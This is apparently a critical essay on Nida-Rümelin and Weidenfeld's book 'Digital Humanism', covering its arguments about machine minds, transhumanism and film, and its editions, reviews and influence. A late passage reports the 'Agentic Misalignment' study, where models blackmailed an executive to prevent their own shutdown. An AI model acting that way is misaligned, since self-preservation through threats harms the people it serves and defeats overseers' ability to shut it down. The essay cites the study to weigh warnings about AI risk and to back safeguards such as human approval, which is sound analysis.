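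AI systems have meanwhile settled some well-known open problems. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

These proofs refute the division of labour in chapter 11, where people hand over the algorithmic parts of their thinking to computers and have to do the rest themselves. They also make premise 2 much less appealing. A rule-governed machine has now found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over four decades, even though mathematicians find proofs without following a recipe they could write down. In *Digital Humanism*, a 2023 interview by the Bavarian research institute bidt, Nida-Rümelin called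 ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" that pulls information from sources. Whether or not that was a fair description in 2023, it cannot apply to a system that proves something no source had proved.

Gödel's theorem still applies to these models, and producing more proofs will not enable a machine to prove every mathematical truth. Nobody has shown that people can do that either. The proofs also don't show that a model understands what it has proved.

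The philosophical argument is about understanding and comes from the American philosopher John Searle. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Notes in Chinese arrive through a slot in the door, and she composes replies by following a manual in her own language. A Chinese speaker outside concludes that somebody in the room speaks Chinese. But the woman does not know what the signs refer to and intends nothing by them. Her use of the signs lacks intentionality, the mind's being directed towards something. "Digital Humanism" argues that a computer is in the same situation and that a proof of VP ≠ VNP would not change that. Critics of Searle have replied that the whole system of woman and manual might understand Chinese. Searle answered that she could learn the manual by heart and still not understand a word.

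"Digital Humanism" also endorses a later argument of Searle's, which it calls "radical, simple, and true". Searle argues that symbols have meaning only for those who use them. A computer contains only electrical states, which people interpret as symbols and rules, and physics does not describe algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Gödel, because if an algorithm exists only in the user's interpretation, it is no longer a plain fact about computers that they run on algorithms. Physics does not describe meanings in a brain either, and the book accepts this in chapter 20, where it says that intentions and reasons are not possible objects of physics. Since a physical description leaves out understanding in both cases, it cannot show that the computer lacks any.

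### Puritans, engineers and transhumanists

"Digital Humanism" argues that strong AI owes much of its appeal to a religious inheritance. It uses the term "Silicon Valley ideology" for the hope that digital technology will bring a transparent, error-free paradise and finally surpass the human. It traces this hope to the Puritan dream of a world of the pure and righteous who have left filth and sin behind. In this ideology, software engineers take God's place as the creators of a hyper-rational machine that improves itself. Weidenfeld's dissertation also found Puritan roots for alien abduction, and both arguments have the same weakness, since a resemblance does not establish descent. Neither the introduction nor the afterword quotes an entrepreneur who expresses this hope. The book also traces the dream of a calculable world to the Pythagoreans, the Stoics and Leibniz, none of whom drew on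 New England Puritanism.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that transhumanism starts by improving human beings and ends by overcoming them. Chapter 19 opens with the 2014 film "RoboCop", in which a scientist builds the maimed policeman Alex into a robotic suit. Alex is slower than a robot because he considers whether it is right to shoot. The scientist therefore adds a visor that takes over in combat, and a chip that makes Alex believe the decisions are still his own. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not object to glasses or hearing aids, and they welcome what robotic limbs could do for paralysed people. But they want technology to stay within the limits of the human condition, and they regard the wish for immortality as regressive and narcissistic.

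"RoboCop" supports a narrower complaint, that a company controls Alex without his knowledge. "Digital Humanism" notes that this problem does not arise for Tony Stark, the hero of "Iron Man", who designs and controls his own suit. Its only argument against Stark comes from Freud.

Transhumanists reject this description of them. Vogt (2023), a critic of the Rome-based philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, calls him one of the movement's most prominent representatives. In an essay directed at Jürgen Habermas and others, not at the couple, Sorgner (2023) points out that transhumanism has no rites, saviours, prayers or commandments, and that its supporters change their minds in response to new scientific results. He says it is a caricature to claim that they all want to upload their personalities to a hard disk and live for ever, and he finds uploading highly implausible himself. He sees transhumanism's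 central aim as widening people's present limits to give them a better chance of a flourishing life.

This answers the charge that transhumanism is a religion better than the charge that it seeks to overcome the human. Sorgner doubts that there will still be human beings in 400,000 years, because they will either have died out or developed further, and he considers it morally appropriate to intervene in evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes that this would break with humanism. His *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* presents transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. In a passage that First Things quotes critically in *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, he says that dignity depends on what we are and can become, not on "our pedigree or our causal origin". This is hard for Weidenfeld and her co-author to reject, because they lean towards Kant's view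 that dignity rests on the capacity to weigh reasons, and an enhanced being might weigh them better than anybody does now.

### Human authorship

Sorgner's position is closer to digital humanism than either side might like. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Nyholm describes him as a pluralist about the good life who wants people to be free to use technology in pursuing it. All four arguments lead back to what Nida-Rümelin calls human authorship, people's capacity to weigh reasons, act on them and answer for their own lives. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld deny machines dignity and thought because machines do not act on reasons of their own, and they oppose transhumanism where it abandons the conditions under which people can act on theirs. Feelings matter, in their view, because nobody can weigh another person's interests without empathy.

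"Digital Humanism" explains authorship through "The Matrix". In the second film, a program called the Merovingian tells Neo that choice is an illusion and that only cause and effect are real. Weidenfeld and Nida-Rümelin reply that if a decision were already fixed before anyone began to weigh reasons, there would be behaviour but no action. Randomness would not make a decision free either. Agent Smith, a program that has escaped its makers' control, is unpredictable but no freer for it. Weidenfeld and Nida-Rümelin also borrow Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict all future knowledge, because it would then be present knowledge. This counts against perfect forecasts, but a process can be determined even if nobody can forecast it.

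"Digital Humanism" therefore rejects compatibilism, the view that people can be free in a fully determined world as long as they can do what they want. It argues that people who are authors of their own lives must also set their own goals. A compatibilist could answer that causes may work through the weighing of reasons, and that a juror is still free when she follows the evidence to the only verdict it supports. If that is right, people can be authors of their lives even if physics determines what they do, and running on an algorithm would not obviously prevent a machine from being an author too. The emergentism of chapter 20 does little to answer this objection, because it allows physical laws to explain every physical event in an organism.

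Their ethics also depends on authorship. VIKI, the central computer in "I, Robot", confines people to their homes and has those who resist shot, in order to save humanity. She reasons like an optimiser, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld object that this treats all people as one collective. A woman may accept two hard years of study for a better career, because both are parts of her own life, but doctors may not let an injured motorcyclist die so that his organs can save several others. This is a good objection to VIKI's goal but not to software in general, since a programmer can forbid certain options before the optimising starts.

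The plainest example in "Digital Humanism" comes from insurance rather than film. An employee misunderstood a customer and entered the wrong kind of cover. For weeks the company's software sent out letters, debited the customer's account and threatened legal action, although everyone the customer reached agreed that it was a mistake. This stopped only when a phone call reached someone who intervened. "Digital Humanism" calls for a legal right to speak to a human being in such cases. One could defend that right even if the software could think, because the customer would still need someone to answer for what it did.

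## From the joint book to the public debate on AI

Nida-Rümelin brought the phrase "digital humanism" into the couple's work. In *Humanismo digital*, the 2026 Spanish edition, the couple recall that he had used it for years in conversations and debates, where it provoked both argument and political interest, and that they then decided to set out the basic ideas together.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld were due to present their book at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences on 2 November 2018. The publisher, Piper, organised the evening with the academy's working group on responsibility, machine learning and AI, and the programme lists both as speakers. The moderator was Christoph Markschies, a historian of Christianity, which suited a book that warns that AI is becoming a substitute for religion.

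The book then won the main Bruno Kreisky Prize for the Political Book for 2018. The Karl-Renner-Institut, the political academy of Austria's Social Democrats, awards the prize every year with the party's educational organisation. According to the Bruno Kreisky Forum's *Bruno-Kreisky-Preis für das Politische Buch* (2024), it honours writing that stands for values such as freedom, social justice, solidarity and democracy. Earlier winners include Amartya Sen, Joseph Stiglitz, Charles Taylor and, in 2017, Arundhati Roy. The Renner-Institut's *Bruno-Kreisky-Preis für das politische Buch* lists the winners from 1993 to 2024, and judging by the titles, no other main prize went to a book on AI. The award names both authors without distinction. It recognises the book's politics and is little evidence of whether the arguments on consciousness or Gödel work.

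### Five editions

| Date | Edition | Publisher | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | German original | Piper | A separate foreword by each author; 16 illustrations |
| 2019 | Italian | FrancoAngeli | Translation |
| 2022 | English, open access | Springer | One joint preface |
| October 2023 | German paperback | Piper | New title; chapters on ChatGPT and the metaverse |
| 2026 | Spanish | Universidad Pedagógica Nacional, Bogotá | Commentaries by the translators; a critical introduction |

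The paperback, *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What can and may artificial intelligence do?"), moves "digital humanism" into the subtitle (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2023). Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld added material on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier, and on the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook's parent company was then promoting. The ChatGPT material has aged better, because public interest in the metaverse soon faded.

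In *What is digital humanism*, an article for bidt, Nida-Rümelin cites the paperback when he criticises people who treat ChatGPT as a knowledgeable adviser that understands their questions and wants to help. This extends the book's charge of animism to chatbots. He thinks that people who credit a digital network with a mind may also start to see themselves as digital networks, and then nobody would really deliberate or be responsible for anything. But people can take a chatbot's advice without believing that it understands them, just as they can trust a satnav, so the number of ChatGPT users is poor evidence of how many people are animists.

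The Spanish edition grew out of a doctoral seminar in education held in Bogotá in November 2022. The participants translated the book from English, and 19 of its 21 chapters include a commentary by the chapter's translator. In a long introduction to Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, the editors, Rocío Rueda Ortiz and Claudia Rozo Sandoval, share the couple's distrust of technological utopias but raise two objections to the humanism the couple propose instead.

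One objection to digital humanism is that it keeps the human being at the centre, when the state of the planet calls for an ethics that includes other living things. This only partly applies to "Digital Humanism", which sets people above machines but not above animals, and accepts that highly evolved mammals have minds. Still, the book calls for technology to serve human purposes.

The other objection is more damaging. The editors argue that most criticism of digitalisation centres on Europe and the global North and overlooks the costs elsewhere. The global South takes part mainly as a source of data and raw materials and as a market. The authors' preface is open to this complaint. It describes a market-driven American strategy, a state-driven Chinese one, and a possible third way, towards which it sees the European Union moving. People who mine the minerals for the hardware appear in none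 of the three. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld could answer that human authorship belongs to a miner as much as to an insurance customer in Munich, but they would then have to say what it requires of the companies that buy the minerals.

Rueda Ortiz and Rozo Sandoval write about indigenous, peasant and Afro-descendant communities that have adopted digital technology for their own cultural and political purposes. This coincidentally connects to Weidenfeld's dissertation, which dealt with Native Americans as figures in other people's stories.

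The editors' view of ChatGPT is close to the authors' view. They think that such systems handle syntax well, while meaning remains a human matter "for now". By adding "for now", they concede that this could change, whereas the book's Chinese-room argument holds that no program could ever understand anything merely by following rules.

### Reviews

Newspaper reviews of the book are hard to trace. The Catholic journal Communio printed a three-page review, *Was ist digitaler Humanismus?* (2019), which was probably about the book, judging by its title and date. *Digital man?*, a notice from the Italian company foundation Fondazione Pirelli, recommends the book to readers who want a path between the extremes of fearing that machines will end human work and hoping that they will make everyone rich.

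Tan Meng Yoe, of Monash University in Malaysia, reviewed Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's "Digital Humanism" for the journal Religion and Social Communication in 2023. Tan likes the use of films because they record how a culture understands a subject at a given time and make the philosophy accessible. He singles out the chapters on friendship, where "I, Robot" and "Ex Machina" seem to offer a robot friend and Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld explain why software cannot be one. His one criticism is that the attack on Silicon Valley ideology is too general and needs specific examples and case studies. Tan excuses this as outside the book's scope, which is generous, because Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld present digital humanism as the alternative to that ideology, and readers cannot compare the two without seeing what the technology companies propose.

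### The initiative in Vienna

The book's clearest influence was on computer scientists. Hannes Werthner, a former professor at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, helped start its digital humanism initiative. In a January 2024 interview about the initiative's origins, he began with the 2018 book by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld. He had set up an international advisory board around the time the book came out, and computer scientists in the discussions were uneasy about how much their field was changing society. In April 2019 they held a workshop with speakers from law, anthropology, philosophy and other disciplines. The workshop adopted the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. Hans Akkermans, a computer scientist from Amsterdam, had suggested making it a manifesto.

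The initiative seems to have taken a name and an impulse from the book more than a theory. Werthner describes digital humanism as reflective computer science, which studies its own effects with help from other disciplines, and he says it has a long history within computing. His example is network design. Engineers can aim for efficiency or fault tolerance, and the original internet, being decentralised, was built for fault tolerance. This choice has social consequences, but making it doesn't require a view on machine consciousness. Someone who believed in strong AI could also sign the manifesto, although it shares the book's central demand in calling for people to keep making the decisions that affect human rights. The manifesto also calls on regulators to act against technology monopolies.

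Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld attribute the popularity of the term "digital humanism" in Italy to their Italian edition. They also mention that Francesca Bria, president of Italy's innovation fund, speaks of digital humanism as an alternative to digital capitalism, and that the Spanish government supports bodies that help entrepreneurs with "human-centred" technology. None of this shows that the people concerned took their ideas from the book. The phrase also predates the book, as the historian Milad Doueihi published *Pour un humanisme numérique* ("For a Digital Humanism") in 2011.

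By 2026, readers could come to digital humanism through the Vienna Manifesto alone. *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), an issue of the German computing and society journal FIfF-Kommunikation, opens its main theme with an article by Julia Neidhardt on the foundations of digital humanism and the Vienna Manifesto. The issue's theme, a technological, ecological and social transformation of world society, is much broader than that of the 2018 book.

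### Who speaks for the pair

Weidenfeld has made few public appearances on AI. One was the Berlin presentation. TU Wien's profile also lists her among the initiative's speakers but gives no event or date. Nida-Rümelin is much more visible. He is a director of bidt, which runs a regular lecture series with TU Wien. When the institute introduced its digital humanism project in 2023, he and his colleague Klaus Staudacher gave the interview. Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf announced him as the only speaker for a keynote on digital humanism as the alternative to Silicon Valley ideology and recommended the joint book as reading.

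Nida-Rümelin can fairly speak for both himself and Weidenfeld on responsibility, animism and the limits of machines, because he is restating arguments they both published. The claims he has added since are less safe to attribute to her. For example, he says in the Düsseldorf announcement that Silicon Valley is merging a libertarian belief in the global market with Nietzsche's vision of the superhuman. She has not made that claim in anything she published on her own, where her main contribution concerns stories.

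### Robots in the role of aliens

"Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence" (2022) is a short essay by Weidenfeld in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, a volume Werthner co-edited. It begins with the idea that films express people's fears and hopes about technology and also supply the images that shape them. Weidenfeld thinks artists may invent whatever they like, but sees a problem when viewers forget to read the result as a metaphor. She imagines a film in which robots do the housework as slaves and the hero has to overcome his prejudice against them. In her view, viewers can learn nothing about future robots from such a film, because its robots stand for underprivileged people.

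This is often right, but a story can be both metaphor and prediction, and the joint book treats "Ex Machina" as a guide to what a real AI would lack. There are also better ways of applying fiction to reality than believing it. bidt's *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2026) announces a lecture by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan on whether researchers can predict the social effects of technologies that exist only in a science-fiction writer's mind. On that approach, a film is a source of hypotheses, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Weidenfeld could accept this, since she calls only an "inadequate" import of fiction useless.

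She then applies the scheme from her dissertation to the robots in films of the past two decades or so, dividing them into innocent, sometimes even spiritual robots and demonic ones. Americans had earlier pictured Native Americans, and then aliens, in these two ways, and robots now fill the same role.

Digitalisation as a whole is likewise portrayed as heaven or hell. The heaven is Puritan, transparent and pure, with blue skies and everything connected. Weidenfeld finds it in the pictures that accompany talk of the digital future, including one that shows evolution running from the ape through homo sapiens to "homo digitalis", holding a phone. She compares this with Henry Ford's 1919 promise that mass production would bring "a new heaven and a new earth". The philosopher Claudia Paganini has since made a related argument, that AI is turning into a new deity, and says in the interview *KI*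 (2026) that she has received death threats for it. There is no sign that Paganini drew on Weidenfeld.

In this part of the essay, Weidenfeld connects Puritan purity with the fact that everything in a digital universe is either 0 or 1, with no ambiguity. This link is only a play on words, because programmers also use zeros and ones to store shades of grey and degrees of doubt. A chatbot, for example, works by calculating probabilities for the next word.

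Hell takes three forms in the essay. The first is a world that commerce has taken over, as in "Blade Runner" or "Minority Report", with its intrusive advertising. The second is a dictatorship in which one ruler uses digital means to impose uniformity. The third is the world of "The Matrix", where people have lost all self-determination. Weidenfeld traces both heaven and hell to an older wish to make a lifelike companion, which she illustrates with E. T. A. Hoffmann's tale "The Sandman", whose hero falls in love with an automaton. She approvingly quotes the slogan "get a relationship" from Kathleen Richardson, a critic of sex robots.

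### Musk, Hawking and the evil Other

In the essay's most contentious claim, Weidenfeld writes that when Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking warns of the dangers of robots, they "serve the same old primitivist cliché of the evil Other". She denies that such warnings are realistic descriptions and argues that they follow an existing story and so spread it again.

She quotes neither Musk nor Hawking, but Musk's language fits her argument very well. In 2014 he compared the development of AI to "summoning the demon", which is close to how Puritan captives had described their captors. Hawking's view is harder to fit. He told the BBC in the same year that full AI could end the human race, which also sounds like the old story. In 2015, however, he explained that he was worried about competence, not malice. A highly competent AI could harm people as a side effect of pursuing its goals, just as people building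 a dam might flood an anthill without hating the ants.

A warning that fits the cliché may still be true. Mary Rowlandson pictured her captors as demons, but she really was a captive, and a reader who dismissed her whole account as a stock story would have been wrong about the abduction. The scheme is also too broad to help here, because if the good robot and the evil robot are both clichés, almost any strong statement about AI will match one or the other, whether or not it is correct.

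Unlike aliens, AI systems can be examined, and more evidence is available now than when Weidenfeld wrote. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers by having each handle email for an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

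The study is not evidence that AI will end the human race, but it supports a narrower warning that a capable system may act against the people it works for. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no model behaving this way in real use. The models may even have been repeating a story from the human writing they learn from, which includes science fiction. Fiction would then be shaping the machines as well as the audience, a form of Weidenfeld's loop that she did not describe. Still, the study describes a danger in the sober way Weidenfeld asks for, without portraying AI as a demon. That danger does not depend on machines having intentions, since a blackmail email does harm whether or not the program that sent it wanted anything.

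So the claim about Musk and Hawking fails as an objection to what they said, though it can still be a fair complaint about how some people say it.

### What the fantasies leave out

Weidenfeld's better argument is that visions of salvation and doom use up energy that people need for concrete ethical problems. Ford's prophecy shows how this might happen. The car brought road deaths and exhaust fumes, not paradise or the end of the world. Speed limits, seat belts and cleaner engines helped against these harms. A long public dispute about whether the car was humanity's salvation would have contributed nothing to any of these measures.

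A story about an evil machine also makes the machine the main character. If a company's email program blackmailed somebody, such a story would lead people to ask whether the program was wicked. It would be more useful to ask who let it read everyone's messages, who checked what it sent, and who had the power to stop it. Lynch and colleagues give advice that addresses these questions. They want a person to approve any action that cannot be undone, and they want companies to think carefully about how much information a model can see. People make these decisions and can be held responsible for them. Weidenfeld's closing reminder that digital tools "were neither made by demons nor angels, but by humans for humans" is therefore good practical advice, including for those who take the danger more seriously than she does.

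Her essay is weak on the neglected problems, naming hardly any apart from sex robots. Rueda Ortiz and Rozo Sandoval, in Bogotá, give a better list: companies and states that hoard personal data, algorithms that reproduce discrimination by race and class, and automated decisions that leave people with less and less say. All of these can do harm without any advance towards superhuman machines.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of doom pushes such problems aside. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This counts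 against the idea that one fear simply drives out another in people's minds. A version of Weidenfeld's argument could still hold for institutions, because parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space.
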